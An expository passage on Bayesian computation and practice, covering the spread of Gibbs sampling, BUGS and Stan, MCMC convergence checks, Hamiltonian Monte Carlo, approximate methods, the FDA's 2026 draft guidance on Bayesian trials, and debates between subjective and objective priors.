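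Tanner and Wong reply that by 1987 research departments had their own minicomputers, where staff could run jobs overnight for free. The Gemans had managed with the machines of 1984. Doctoral students in statistics had routinely studied Markov chains since the mid-1970s. Yet in 1987 leading Bayesians still recommended quadrature, Laplace's approximation and importance sampling.

In their view, the real obstacle was the form of the problems. A physicist's system has hundreds of identical particles that all obey the same law, and the pixels in a picture are roughly similar. A typical statistical model has a few unknowns of different kinds, and its likelihood may be hard even to calculate. Someone had to add the right unobserved variables before the physicists' method was useful.

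A rough calculation supports them on computing power. Gelfand and colleagues needed at most ten cycles of 100 chains, or 9,000 draws, to analyze the six batches with the prior that gives a proper posterior. In 1953 the computer at Los Alamos attempted 224 moves of a disk in three minutes, checking each move for overlaps with other disks. If drawing a number from a gamma or normal distribution took about as long as one move, that machine could have done the analysis in two hours. Few statisticians had access to such a machine in the 1950s, but many had a better one by 1980. Desktop computers explain well why the method spread so fast after 1990, when people could try a model, change it and try again, but not why hardly anyone had tried the method before.

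Tanner and Wong's own explanation, which gives their 1987 paper a central place, fits some models better than others. For the genetic data, someone had to think of splitting the first class in two, but the model for the six batches needed no such step. Lindley and Smith had set out hierarchical models of this kind in 1972, with the group means as explicit unknowns and convenient distributions at every level. Hastings had explained in 1970 how to change one unknown at a time. People seem not to have connected his method with these models.

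Bayesians had another chance to learn about the Gibbs sampler at the Valencia meeting in 1987, where Stuart Geman described it and showed how to draw each unknown given the rest. The editors of the proceedings summarized his talk as a review of image processing. Geman did not promote the method, calling such techniques "poor substitutes for the efficient dedicated algorithms" that practical work required.

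Adrian Smith had worked on both models and computation for years. After his 1972 paper with Lindley, he turned to quadrature, and in the summer of 1986 he gave ten lectures in Ohio on hierarchical models, which covered computing at length but did not yet include a fully developed Gibbs sampler. In June 1989, he presented the sampler as a general method at a workshop in Sherbrooke, Quebec. Robert and Casella, who both attended, recalled two decades later how much its breadth had shocked the audience.

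## Software, error checks and newer samplers, 1991–2026

In 1990 a statistician who wanted to use Gibbs sampling had to work out each full conditional distribution by hand and write a program to draw from it. Gilks, Thomas and Spiegelhalter reported in *A language and program for complex Bayesian modelling* (1994) that writing and debugging such a program took from a few days to several weeks, and that changing the model might take several more hours. People using standard software for conventional regression could specify a model in minutes and change it in seconds.

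### Stating a model in BUGS

Their answer was BUGS, short for "Bayesian inference using Gibbs sampling", a program that builds the sampler from a description of the model. For the six batches of five measurements that Gelfand and his colleagues had analysed, the description might be:

```
model {
  for (i in 1:6) {
    for (j in 1:5) {
      y[i,j] ~ dnorm(theta[i], tau.within)
    }
    theta[i] ~ dnorm(mu, tau.between)
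  }
  mu ~ dnorm(0, 0.0001)
  tau.within ~ dgamma(0.001, 0.001)
  tau.between ~ dgamma(0.5, 1)
}
```

A line with `~` gives a quantity its distribution. Each measurement `y[i,j]` is normal around its batch's true mean, `theta[i]`, and the six true means are normal around `mu`. The second number in `dnorm` is the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so 0.0001 gives `mu` a prior standard deviation of 100. Lunn, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) admit in *The BUGS project* that using precision can confuse people. The convention dates from the early versions of BUGS, which used conjugate formulas wherever possible.

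To find the full conditional distribution of an unknown, the program multiplies the density on the line that defines it by the densities on the lines that use it. For `theta[3]`, these are its own line and the lines for the five measurements in batch 3. The other lines don't contain `theta[3]`, so they cancel. The program then checks whether the product has a standard form. Here the prior and the data are both normal, so the product is a normal distribution that the program can compute from a formula and draw from directly. For products with no standard form, the first versions used a kind of rejection sampling that works if the logarithm of the density is concave, and later versions added the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.

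Users could now change a model by editing a line. Replacing the first `dnorm(theta[i], tau.within)` with `dt(theta[i], tau.within, 4)` gives the measurements a distribution with thicker tails, so one extreme value has less influence. If a measurement is missing from the data file, the program treats it as another unknown and redraws it in every cycle.

Gilks and colleagues illustrated this with a problem in which no worker's data were complete. One study recorded which workers were ill but not which chemicals or dusts they had been exposed to at work. Another study, of different workers, recorded exposure but not illness. Both recorded people's jobs, so the model could link the studies through the exposure rates in each job. With 1,000 workers and four substances, there were 4,000 unknown exposures, but the description of the model still fitted on a page.

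The Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge began work on BUGS in 1989, while Gelfand and Smith were working 80 miles away in Nottingham. According to Lunn and colleagues, the two projects were entirely independent. BUGS grew out of research on expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. Designers of these systems kept the facts about a subject separate from the routine that drew conclusions from them. The Cambridge group showed a prototype at the Valencia meeting in April 1991 and released the first version in 1993. They sent it out on disks and asked for a voluntary £25.

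### How far Bayesian methods spread

Meetings also helped spread Bayesian simulation. In February 1991 a conference at Ohio State University had three days of talks on the subject, including applications to HIV infection, archaeology and gene mapping. A Royal Statistical Society meeting on the Gibbs sampler in May 1992 led to 49 pages of printed discussion. Robert and Casella quote Peter Clifford's opening remark there, that one used to be able to tell Bayesians by their "tendency to hold meetings in isolated parts of Spain". By 2009 the Windows version of BUGS had more than 30,000 registered users, in fields from fisheries to insurance.

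In *The growth of Bayesian methods in statistics and economics since 1970*, Poirier (2006) searched the journals of several disciplines for the words "Bayes" and "Bayesian". He found growth in statistics and in economic theory, but much less in econometrics, where economists fit models to data. Theorists often use "Bayesian" to describe the people in their models, who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and such models seldom need a Markov chain. The word could therefore spread in economics without better computation. Econometricians had been among the first Bayesians to use random sampling, but better computation was not enough to convert their field. Marketing researchers often have a little data on each of many customers, which gives them good reason to use hierarchical models, and the journal *Marketing Science* published more and more Bayesian papers from the mid-1990s.

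Bayesian statistics was already growing before 1990, as the Valencia meetings show, so sampling can't have caused that growth. But it is the best explanation for the rapid increase in applications afterwards. Robert and Casella recall a flood of papers in the early 1990s on models that had been intractable. Many of these models were hierarchical, and Lindley and Smith had published their general form twenty years earlier.

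### What 10,000 cycles are worth

Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble one another, so they contain less information than the same number of independent draws. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well. For a long run of N draws, it is

N / (1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …))

where rₖ is the correlation between values k cycles apart.

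Suppose two unknowns, x and y, are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Given x, the Gibbs sampler draws y from a normal distribution with mean 0.9x. It then draws a new x from a normal distribution with mean 0.9y. The new x is on average 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times the old one, so values of x that are k cycles apart have a correlation of 0.81ᵏ. These correlations add up to 0.81/0.19, or 4.26. Dividing the number of cycles by 1 plus twice this sum, or 9.53, gives the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean of x equally well. For 10,000 cycles, that is about 1,050. The standard error of the mean is 0.031, about three times the 0.010 that 10,000 independent draws would give.

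| Correlation between x and y | Effective sample size of 10,000 cycles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,050 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 10 |

The figure depends on what the user wants to estimate. For the average of x², the correlations shrink faster, and the run with a correlation of 0.9 is equivalent to about 2,080 independent draws.

Changing the unknowns can solve the problem. In this example x + y and x − y are independent, so a sampler that redraws these two instead of x and y produces independent draws. But with dozens of unknowns, it may be hard to see which combinations to use.

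In practice users have to estimate the correlations from the run itself, which works only if the chain has moved through the whole distribution several times. An effective sample size calculated from a chain that has barely moved, such as Hastings's chain with steps of 0.001, can be as misleading as his estimate of the error.

### Comparing several chains

Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed starting several chains at widely scattered points and checking whether they end up in agreement. If W is the average variance within the chains and V is the variance of the chains' averages, their measure for runs of n draws is essentially

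R̂ = √((n − 1)/n + V/W)

Suppose four chains of 1,000 draws have averages of 2.0, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.3, and the variance within each is 1. Then V, the variance of the four averages, is 0.37 and R̂ is 1.17. If the chains had all reached the same distribution, their averages would be nearly equal and R̂ would be close to 1.

The statistician Charles Geyer preferred one long chain to several, because the user has to discard the early cycles of every chain, while it is still settling down. This was a reasonable objection when a computer could run only one chain at a time, but it matters less now that most computers can run four at once.

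For years many people accepted any R̂ below 1.1. But R̂ can be 1.1 when the standard deviation of the chains' averages is 0.46 times that of the posterior, which is a large disagreement. In 2021 Aki Vehtari, Gelman and three colleagues recommended a threshold of 1.01, which reduces that figure to 0.14. They also revised R̂ to detect chains that have the same average but different spreads. If two chains both average 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the original R̂ is 1. The revised version also compares how far the draws lie from their overall median. Those distances average 0.8 in the first chain and 2.4 in the second, and applying the formula to them gives 1.30. The revision also uses the draws' ranks, so that a few enormous values cannot dominate the result. Vehtari and his colleagues recommended an effective sample size of at least 400 from four chains as well.

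These checks cannot detect a region that every chain has missed. Suppose 70 per cent of a posterior lies in a normal peak at 0 and 30 per cent in another at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Halfway between them, the density is about 190,000 times lower than at the higher peak. Four chains that start near 0 and take small steps will almost certainly stay there. Their R̂ will be close to 1 and their effective sample sizes may be large, but their estimate of the posterior mean will be near 0 instead of 3.

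If two of the chains start near 10, R̂ will be about 5.9 and the user will know that something is wrong. But the user still can't tell from the draws that the peaks contain 70 and 30 per cent of the probability, because the number of chains at each peak depends only on where the user started them.

In 1996 James Propp and David Wilson found a way to sample without having to judge when a chain has settled. Their method runs chains from every possible starting state, using the same random numbers for each, and starts them far enough in the past that they have all merged by the present. The state they share at that point is an exact draw from the target distribution. Statisticians were excited for a few years, but Robert and Casella explain that such a sampler is usually close to impossible to construct for a practical model.

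A more useful check is to run the software on invented data. The user draws values for the unknowns from the prior, simulates data from them, runs the sampler, and repeats this many times. If the program is correct, its 90 per cent posterior intervals will contain the values that produced the data in 90 per cent of the repetitions. The check can reveal programming errors and chains that fail to settle, but it doesn't show whether the model suits the real data.

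### A posterior that does not exist

Hobert and Casella warned in *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling* (1996) that full conditional distributions can each be valid yet not belong to any joint distribution, and that the sampler will run on them anyway.

An example with two unknowns shows this. Suppose x has an exponential distribution with mean 1/y given y, and y has an exponential distribution with mean 1/x given x. Both distributions are easy to draw from. The only joint density that fits both is proportional to e^(−xy), but the volume under that surface is infinite, so it can't be scaled to give a total probability of one. Each cycle of the sampler multiplies x by the ratio of two independent random numbers, so the logarithm of x follows a random walk that never settles. After 100 cycles, x has typically grown or shrunk by a factor of tens of millions.

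The trouble is easy to see in that example, but it may not be in a hierarchical model, because the infinite area can lie in a region that the chain seldom visits. This happened with the six batches under the 1/A prior.

The problem arises only with priors of infinite total area, which were common because people used them to represent ignorance. The usual remedy was a similar-looking prior with a finite area, such as the `dgamma(0.001, 0.001)` in the description above, so that the posterior exists. But if someone uses such a prior for the variation between a few groups that hardly differ, the results can depend heavily on the choice of 0.001.

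### Moves with momentum

The Metropolis algorithm's steps have to be small when there are many unknowns. In 1997 Gareth Roberts, Gelman and Walter Gilks found that, in the simple case of many independent unknowns of the same kind, the best step size is the one at which the algorithm accepts about 23 per cent of proposed steps. For 100 standard normal unknowns, this means changing each by about a quarter of a standard deviation at a time, and about 300 steps give as much information as one independent draw.

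*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* uses the slope of the posterior to make longer moves. Simon Duane and three other physicists introduced it in 1987 for calculations about quarks, and Radford Neal brought it into Bayesian statistics in the 1990s. We can picture the posterior as a landscape whose height is minus the logarithm of the density, so that probable values lie in the valleys. The algorithm places a ball at the current values, gives it a random push, and follows it as it rolls. The ball can travel a long way without ending up anywhere very improbable, because the slopes bend its path back toward the valleys.

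In the simplest version, each unknown has a momentum p, drawn afresh from a standard normal distribution at the start of every move. The total energy is the height plus half the sum of the squared momenta. The algorithm follows the motion in short steps of length ε:

1. Change each momentum by −ε/2 times the slope at the current position.
2. Change each position by ε times its momentum.
3. Change each momentum again by −ε/2 times the slope at the new position.

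For a single standard normal unknown x, the height is x²/2 and the slope is x. With ε = 0.5, a start at x = −1 and a push of 1.5, the ball moves as follows:

| Step | Position | Momentum | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 1.625 |
| 1 | −0.13 | 1.78 | 1.594 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.62 | 1.613 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 1.663 |

A real ball without friction would keep the same energy, but the short steps raise it by 0.038. The algorithm corrects this error with the Metropolis rule, accepting the final position with probability e^(−0.038), or 0.96. The proof of detailed balance relies on the motion being reversible, so a ball that starts at 1.49 with a momentum of −1.05 returns to −1 in three steps.

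With 100 independent unknowns of this kind, the algorithm would still accept about three quarters of such moves, even though each accepted move makes the new values almost unrelated to the old ones. It needs only about six slope calculations for each independent draw, while the Metropolis algorithm needs 300 density calculations. A slope usually takes a few times as long to calculate as a density, so the saving in time is less than fiftyfold, but it grows with the number of unknowns. Real posteriors, with correlated unknowns on different scales, take more computation with either method.

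### The No-U-Turn sampler and Stan

The user still has to choose the size and number of the steps. With too few steps, the ball wanders like a Metropolis chain, and with too many it comes back near its starting point, as it does after about 12 steps in the example. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was mainly for experts until someone automated these choices.

Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman automated the choice of path length and step size in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the *No-U-Turn sampler*, published in full in 2014. The sampler extends the path forwards and backwards in time, repeatedly doubling its length, until the ends start to approach each other. It then picks a point on the path at random, using a rule that preserves the posterior. During the early cycles it also adjusts the step size to reach a target acceptance rate.

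Hoffman, Gelman and others built the sampler into Stan, a program first released in 2012 and named after Stanislaw Ulam. As in BUGS, the user writes a model. Stan computes the slopes by applying the rules of calculus to each operation in the code, so the user doesn't have to derive them by hand.

Slopes exist only for quantities that vary continuously. In the study of workers, each of the 4,000 exposures was either present or absent, and BUGS could redraw them one at a time. A Stan user has to remove them from the model by adding up the probabilities of all 16 combinations of the four substances for each worker. With 20 substances, there would be over a million combinations per worker.

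Hierarchical models caused a different problem. A step of 1 is reasonable if hospitals' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 4, but it overshoots badly if the standard deviation is 0.1. Because the standard deviation is unknown, the posterior contains both a wide region and a narrow neck, and no single step size suits both. Stan warns the user when the energy error becomes very large, which often means that the chain cannot enter the neck; BUGS gave no such warning. The usual remedy is to write each hospital's effect as μ + √A × z, where A is the variance between hospitals, and to sample z, which has a standard normal prior regardless of A. This works well when there is little data on each hospital, but the original form is often better when there is a lot.

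### Faster and less exact

Martin and colleagues describe a "second computational revolution" in this century, prompted by larger and more complex problems. Several of its methods lack the guarantee that a longer run brings the answer closer to the true posterior.

*Variational* methods choose a simple family of distributions and search for the member closest to the posterior. The search is often much faster than sampling, but more computing time can't make the answer better than the family allows. For the two normal unknowns with a correlation of 0.9, the closest independent approximation by the usual measure has the right means but gives each unknown a variance of 0.19 instead of 1. Its 95 per cent interval for either unknown therefore contains only 61 per cent of the posterior probability.

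Håvard Rue, Sara Martino and Nicolas Chopin published the *integrated nested Laplace approximation* in 2009. It applies to models in which most unknowns are normally distributed given the values of a few others. For example, the log odds of recovery in 20 hospitals might be normal given their common mean and variance. Trying 15 values for each of those two requires only 225 approximations, each covering all 20 hospitals, instead of a grid over all 22 unknowns. In fields such as disease mapping, the method gives answers in seconds or minutes when a Markov chain might take hours. But it works only for this class of models, and the number of approximations grows quickly if more than a few unknowns lie outside the normal part.

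*Approximate Bayesian computation* is for models that people can simulate but whose likelihood they cannot calculate, such as models of an epidemic spreading through a population. It draws values from the prior, simulates data from each, and keeps the values whose simulated data resemble the real data. For the drug trial, one would draw a chance of recovery, simulate ten patients, and keep the chance if exactly seven recover. This keeps one draw in 11 on average and gives the exact posterior. With more detailed data an exact match almost never happens, so users compare a few summary figures and accept near misses. The result approximates the posterior given those summaries, blurred by the near misses.

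Researchers can also simulate many pairs of unknowns and data, then train a neural network on them to take a data set and return an approximate posterior. Training may need a very large number of simulations, but the trained network then processes each new data set in a fraction of a second. The method therefore suits someone with thousands of similar data sets, but not someone with a single unusual one. The network's posterior can be too narrow, and it may be badly wrong for real data unlike the training data.

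When accuracy matters more than speed, *pseudo-marginal* methods can keep the Markov chain by putting a random estimate of the likelihood into the Metropolis–Hastings ratio. The chain still converges to the exact posterior if the estimate is right on average and the chain keeps the old estimate until it moves. But noisy estimates can leave the chain stuck for a long time on a value whose likelihood was overestimated.

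### What remains costly

Standard software can now routinely fit a regression or hierarchical model with hundreds of unknowns, provided the posterior has one main peak and the likelihood is quick to calculate. Large data sets are harder because each calculation of the log posterior's slope requires a pass through all the data. A typical Stan run might have four chains of 2,000 cycles with 31 slope calculations per cycle, or about 250,000 passes. If each pass takes a second, the run takes nearly three days on one processor. Running the chains at the same time reduces this to 17 hours, and programs such as MultiBUGS, a newer relative of BUGS from the MRC Biostatistics Unit, support parallel computation. Using a random part of the data for each step is faster, but without a correction it changes the distribution that the chain settles into. With only a few unknowns, a large data set is less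 of a problem because the posterior is usually so close to normal that Laplace's approximation is enough.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does little to help a chain move between separated peaks, because the ball seldom has enough energy to cross the ridge between them. One remedy is to run several chains, one on the posterior itself and the others on progressively flatter versions of it, and let neighbouring chains exchange positions. In the example with peaks at 0 and 10, the density at the midpoint is 190,000 times lower than at the higher peak. Raising the density to the power of one tenth brings the midpoint to about 30 per cent of that peak's height, so a chain on this flatter version crosses easily. The computer has to run all the chains, but the user keeps only the draws from the one on the posterior itself. The flattest chain may still never find a very narrow peak in a space with many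 dimensions.

### The FDA's guidance on drug trials

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance titled *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It mainly covers trials in which a Bayesian analysis provides the primary evidence that a drug works. The guidance is not binding, and the agency gave the public 60 days to comment.

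A company would declare the trial a success if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required posterior probability. The company has to fix a and c in advance, and the guidance describes several ways to choose them.

One way to choose the threshold c is to limit how often a useless drug would pass the trial, usually to 2.5 per cent. With normal data, a flat prior and a single analysis, this means setting c at 0.975. If the company analyses the data after each of ten equal batches and can stop after any of them, a useless drug would pass about 10 per cent of the time at that threshold, so c has to rise to about 0.995. For complicated designs, companies find c by simulating trials. If each simulated trial needs its own Markov chain and takes a minute, 10,000 of them take a week on one processor, and the FDA wants simulations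 to cover the whole plausible range of assumptions.

Where the company and the agency agree, they can instead interpret the posterior probability directly. A posterior probability of 0.98 that the drug works means a 2 per cent chance that it does not, and they decide whether that is low enough. This chance differs from the proportion of useless drugs that pass. If 20 of every 100 drugs tested work, and trials pass 80 per cent of those and 2.5 per cent of the rest, then 16 good drugs and two useless ones will pass, so a drug that passes has an 11 per cent chance of being useless. The guidance also allows companies to propose thresholds that minimize the expected loss from wrong decisions.

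Bayesian methods attract companies mainly because they can use earlier evidence. The FDA expects this to be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to recruit. It had already accepted such an analysis for Rebyota, a treatment made from gut bacteria that prevents repeated infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which it approved in 2022. The analysis of Rebyota's final trial formally included data from an earlier one. Companies also used results from adults in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children, empagliflozin and linagliptin, after reviewers judged the disease similar enough in both groups.

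Earlier patients may differ from the new ones, so the guidance describes ways to discount old data, such as mixing two priors. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recovered in an earlier trial. The company could give half the weight to a prior based on that result, Beta(61, 41), and half to a uniform prior. If seven of ten patients then recover in the new trial, Bayes' theorem raises the weight on the earlier trial from 0.50 to 0.70. If only two recover, the weight falls to 0.13, and the earlier trial has little effect on the conclusion. The company still has to use judgement to choose the initial weights, which the guidance calls the main difficulty.

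Companies should also report how much information the prior contains, expressed as a number of patients. The guidance calls this number an effective sample size too, though it is unrelated to the measure used for correlated draws. Companies should disclose evidence that counts against the drug, explain why they left out any source, and show how the results change under other reasonable priors.

The guidance treats Markov chain Monte Carlo as an ordinary tool whose users must document the number of chains, the length of the runs, the cycles discarded at the start and the convergence checks. It warns that an algorithm may fail to sample part of the posterior, and recommends testing complex models by simulation before choosing one.

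Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, tells companies that they must justify every part of the design, so the message is more than "Bayes is allowed". *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (Oke, September 2026) responded to the agency's move by warning that a biased prior can bias the result. Oke recommends basing priors on published research instead of a single expert's opinion, and always showing an analysis without the informative prior. On this view, Bayesian analyses should supplement rather than replace conventional ones.

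## Whether Bayesian practice still follows Good, Savage and de Finetti

De Finetti wanted a prior to represent the odds at which a particular person would bet. Savage derived it from that person's preferences, and Good accepted rough limits on it, provided the person had tested them against imagined results. Few people who fit Bayesian models today do any of this. A regression with 300 coefficients needs a prior for each of them, and nobody has considered opinions about all 300.

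Fast computation freed people from choosing conjugate priors for convenience, which might have brought practice closer to the theory, but it also let them fit models too large for anyone to hold beliefs about. The American statistician Bradley Efron was editing a journal of applied statistics when he gave the lecture printed as *A 250-Year Argument* (Efron, 2013). He estimated that perhaps a quarter of the journal's papers used Bayes' theorem, and that most of these did not start from genuine prior information. They usually used variations on Jeffreys's standard priors. James Berger had much the same impression in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 2006). Neither reported a count, but their agreement is some evidence, since Efron was sceptical of such priors and Berger was defending them.

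De Finetti's idea of exchangeability has lasted better. Someone who regards the 300 coefficients as exchangeable needs priors only for the mean and variance of their common distribution.

### Vague priors and weakly informative ones

Many users try to stay neutral by choosing a very wide prior. Suppose a doctor gives the log odds of recovery at a hospital a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. This prior puts a 93 per cent probability on the chance of recovery being below 1 in 10,000 or above 9,999 in 10,000. If five patients out of five then recover, the doctor must be 94 per cent sure that the chance is above 9,999 in 10,000.

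A *weakly informative* prior excludes absurd values but little else. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the doctor's prior puts 95 per cent of the probability on chances between 0.05 and 0.95, and five recoveries no longer lead to near-certainty. Users can check what a prior implies by simulating data from it and seeing whether the results look plausible. Good's device of imaginary results works in much the same way.

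Berger calls it "simply wrong" to think that a vague prior with a finite area is safer than one with an infinite area. If the infinite version gives no proper posterior, the finite one only hides the problem. He accepts that such improvised priors often work well, but thinks users then need some other evidence that their answers are sound. Gelman and Robert recall that the first two editions of the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* avoided prior information as far as possible, and that experience has since moved them towards stronger priors.

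### Goldstein's defence of personal priors

The British statistician Michael Goldstein thinks that serious problems require real opinions. In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* (Goldstein, 2006), he imagines two people who make different claims. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and she is right about nine cups out of ten. Harry says he can foresee coin tosses, and he is right about nine out of ten. A significance test gives both results the same p-value, 0.011.

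If the success rate of anyone with a real ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the Bayes factor for ability over guessing is about 18.5 for both Joan and Harry. Someone who gave Joan a 50 per cent chance of having the ability would now be 95 per cent sure of it. Someone who gave Harry one chance in a million would now give him about one in 54,000, and would think a trick more likely.

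Goldstein used to teach with this example until he found that some of his students thought Harry's powers quite plausible. A student who gives those powers a prior probability of 0.1 ends with a posterior probability of 0.67. For published work, Goldstein therefore recommends reporting the conclusions that follow from the whole range of reasonable priors, and calling a case proven only if the evidence would convince everyone whose prior falls in that range. Harry's ten tosses do not meet that standard. This is a good procedure, but someone still has to decide which priors are reasonable.

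Goldstein also reports practical successes. With the telecommunications company BT, his group turned software testers' beliefs about likely faults into a probability model and used it to choose tests. Eight tests chosen this way were together more efficient than the 233 the testers had designed. In another project, engineers had spent one person-year matching a computer model of an oil field to its past output. A Bayesian search found a match four times as good, by the oil company's own measure, in 32 runs of four hours each. These are one advocate's examples, and some of the gain came from better search methods. But the users could compare the results with what they had before, and it is hard to see how a standard prior could have represented what the testers knew.

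The main objection to personal priors is the effort they require. Goldstein accepts that a simple automatic analysis may be enough when the question is unimportant or the data are plentiful.

### Berger's defence of objective ones

An *objective* prior, in Berger's sense, comes from a formal rule and is meant to add as little information as possible. Berger concedes that no data analysis is truly objective, and that the choice of model usually matters more than the prior. He keeps the word "objective" partly because scientists and regulators come to statisticians for objective confirmation, and partly because most people who analyse data are not statisticians and cannot build a personal prior for each problem.

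In 1999 a psychiatrist named Mossman asked Berger how to find the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. The answer depends on three proportions, each known only from a sample: how common the disease is, how often the test is positive in people who have it, and how often it is positive in people who don't. Berger suggested giving each proportion Jeffreys's prior, drawing all three from their posteriors 10,000 times, and applying Bayes' theorem to each set of draws. Mossman did this on a spreadsheet.

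Mossman wanted a confidence interval, and so tested the Bayesian method by simulation, with samples of 20. A 95 per cent interval should miss the true value 2.5 per cent of the time on each side. In one case the Bayesian interval missed 2.8 per cent of the time on one side and 2.4 per cent on the other. A standard interval based on log odds missed 0.04 per cent of the time on one side and 4.4 per cent on the other. The Bayesian intervals were also shorter on average.

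Goldstein replies that an objective analysis answers a substitute question, such as what someone new to this planet would conclude from Harry's ten tosses. He also says that its answers need not have any testable property. Mossman's intervals did have one, but two of Efron's calculations with the test scores of 22 students show that this is not guaranteed in general. For the correlation between two tests, Jeffreys's prior gives a 90 per cent interval of 0.164 to 0.718, almost identical to Neyman's 0.164 to 0.717. But for the share of the variation along the main direction of the scores, it gives 0.68 to 0.89, while a frequentist method gives 0.63 to 0.88.

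Other Bayesians were divided. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted his language was deliberately dramatic. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, argued that all Bayesian work is subjective, and that statisticians should aim for both coherence and probabilities that match observed frequencies. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought that Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data.

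Berger admits that objective priors can be incoherent. They may depend on the design of the experiment and even on the quantity being estimated, so the recommended prior for a mean differs from the one for the mean divided by the standard deviation. But he argues that personal priors are no more coherent in practice, because nobody can state a whole distribution exactly.

### Asking experts for their beliefs

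*Elicitation* is the process of turning an expert's opinions into a probability distribution. A statistician might ask a doctor for an estimate of the chance of recovery that is as likely to be too high as too low, and for a range that has an even chance of containing the true value. If the doctor gives an estimate of 0.6 and a range of 0.5 to 0.7, a Beta(6, 4) distribution fits quite well.

The statistician could instead ask what the doctor would expect after seeing some results. The Beta(6, 4) prior implies that after four recoveries, the next patient has a 10/14 (0.71) chance of recovery. If the doctor says 0.85, that answer implies a prior with the weight of only 2.4 imaginary patients instead of ten. Berger thinks that different methods of questioning will almost always give different priors. He is probably right, but the doctor can notice the conflict and think again, as Savage and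 Good both expected people to do.

Berger's experience shows how hard elicitation can be. In a study of vehicle fuel economy with about 3,000 unknowns, he and his colleagues had no data on some of them and had to ask engineers, who knew some statistics but still needed extensive training. At first the engineers were so overconfident that their priors almost never overlapped, and some did not understand what a positive correlation meant. Berger called it one of the largest elicitations he had seen, yet the team used objective priors for the vast majority of the unknowns because they thought the engineers' time was better spent improving the model.

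Specialists have developed ways to reduce these errors. In O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley's Sheffield method, experts first give their judgements separately, then discuss them and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. In Roger Cooke's method, the organizers test experts on questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to those who score well. This is closer to frequentist thinking, because experts' probabilities are judged by how often they turn out to be right.

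### Testing the model as a whole

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that a prior should express anyone's belief. They point out that most statisticians think their models are false, so their honest prior probability for the whole range of possibilities in the model would be zero. They regard the prior as one more assumption whose consequences the statistician can test, like those of the model's other assumptions. The prior also makes estimates less sensitive to accidents in the data.

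Their main test is the *posterior predictive check*:

1. Draw a value of the unknowns from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a new data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate some feature T of the simulated data.
4. Repeat this many times, and see whether the real data's value of T would be unusual among the simulated ones.

Suppose doctors treat 20 patients in turn. The first 14 recover and the last 6 do not, perhaps because the drug has gone stale. If the doctors assume independent trials with a constant chance of recovery and a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(15, 7), and they give the next patient a 0.68 chance of recovery.

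Let T be the number of times a patient's result differs from the one before. T is 1 in the real data but averages about 8 in the simulated data sets, and only about 8 in 1,000 of them have a T of 1 or 0. The doctors should therefore doubt that the chance of recovery was constant. The check works only if the user chooses a feature that would reveal the fault. If the doctors had chosen the number of recoveries as T, they would have noticed nothing, because they had fitted the model to that number and the simulated average of 13.6 is close to the real 14.

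Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American voters that began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that the model fitted badly, so the researchers let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

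### Savage's theory and the discarded model

A person who follows Savage has no obvious reason to make such a check. If the doctors are certain that the chance of recovery is constant, Bayes' theorem can only redistribute probability among the possible values of that chance. Gelman and Shalizi imagine a statistician who employs a perfectly coherent assistant, who is certain that some version of the model is exactly true. The statistician is not certain of this, and so has to check the assistant's work by other means.

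The orthodox reply, which Gelman and Shalizi quote from a textbook by Mark Schervish, is that people who can imagine other models should include them from the start. Suppose the doctors had given a 1 per cent probability to a single change in the chance of recovery, equally likely to come after any of the first 19 patients, with a uniform prior for the chance before and after it. The data would have multiplied the odds on a change by about 520, raising its probability to 0.84. If the doctors had given a change zero probability, no data could have raised it. Including other models works well for faults the doctors had thought of, but nobody can list every possible fault. Adding "something else" to the list, as Savage once suggested, is open to Barnard's old objection.

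George Box gave a different answer in 1980. He used Bayes' theorem to estimate the unknowns within a model, but criticized the model by asking how unusual the data were under the predictions it made before anyone saw them. In symbols,

p(data, θ) = p(θ | data) × p(data)

The first factor on the right is for estimation and the second for criticism. With 20 patients and the uniform prior, the probability of a T of 1 or 0 before any data were seen was 0.11, so Box's check would not have alarmed the doctors. This probability is higher than 0.008 because the uniform prior allows for chances near 0 or 1, where almost every patient would have the same result. Statisticians still disagree about which kind of check is best.

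Bayesian practice is easier to reconcile with Good's views, because he never asked people to list every possibility in advance and he already allowed significance tests as a shortcut. Goldstein says he cannot remember a single non-trivial Bayesian analysis that followed the textbook rule for changing beliefs. People read, think and notice things that were not in the original plan.

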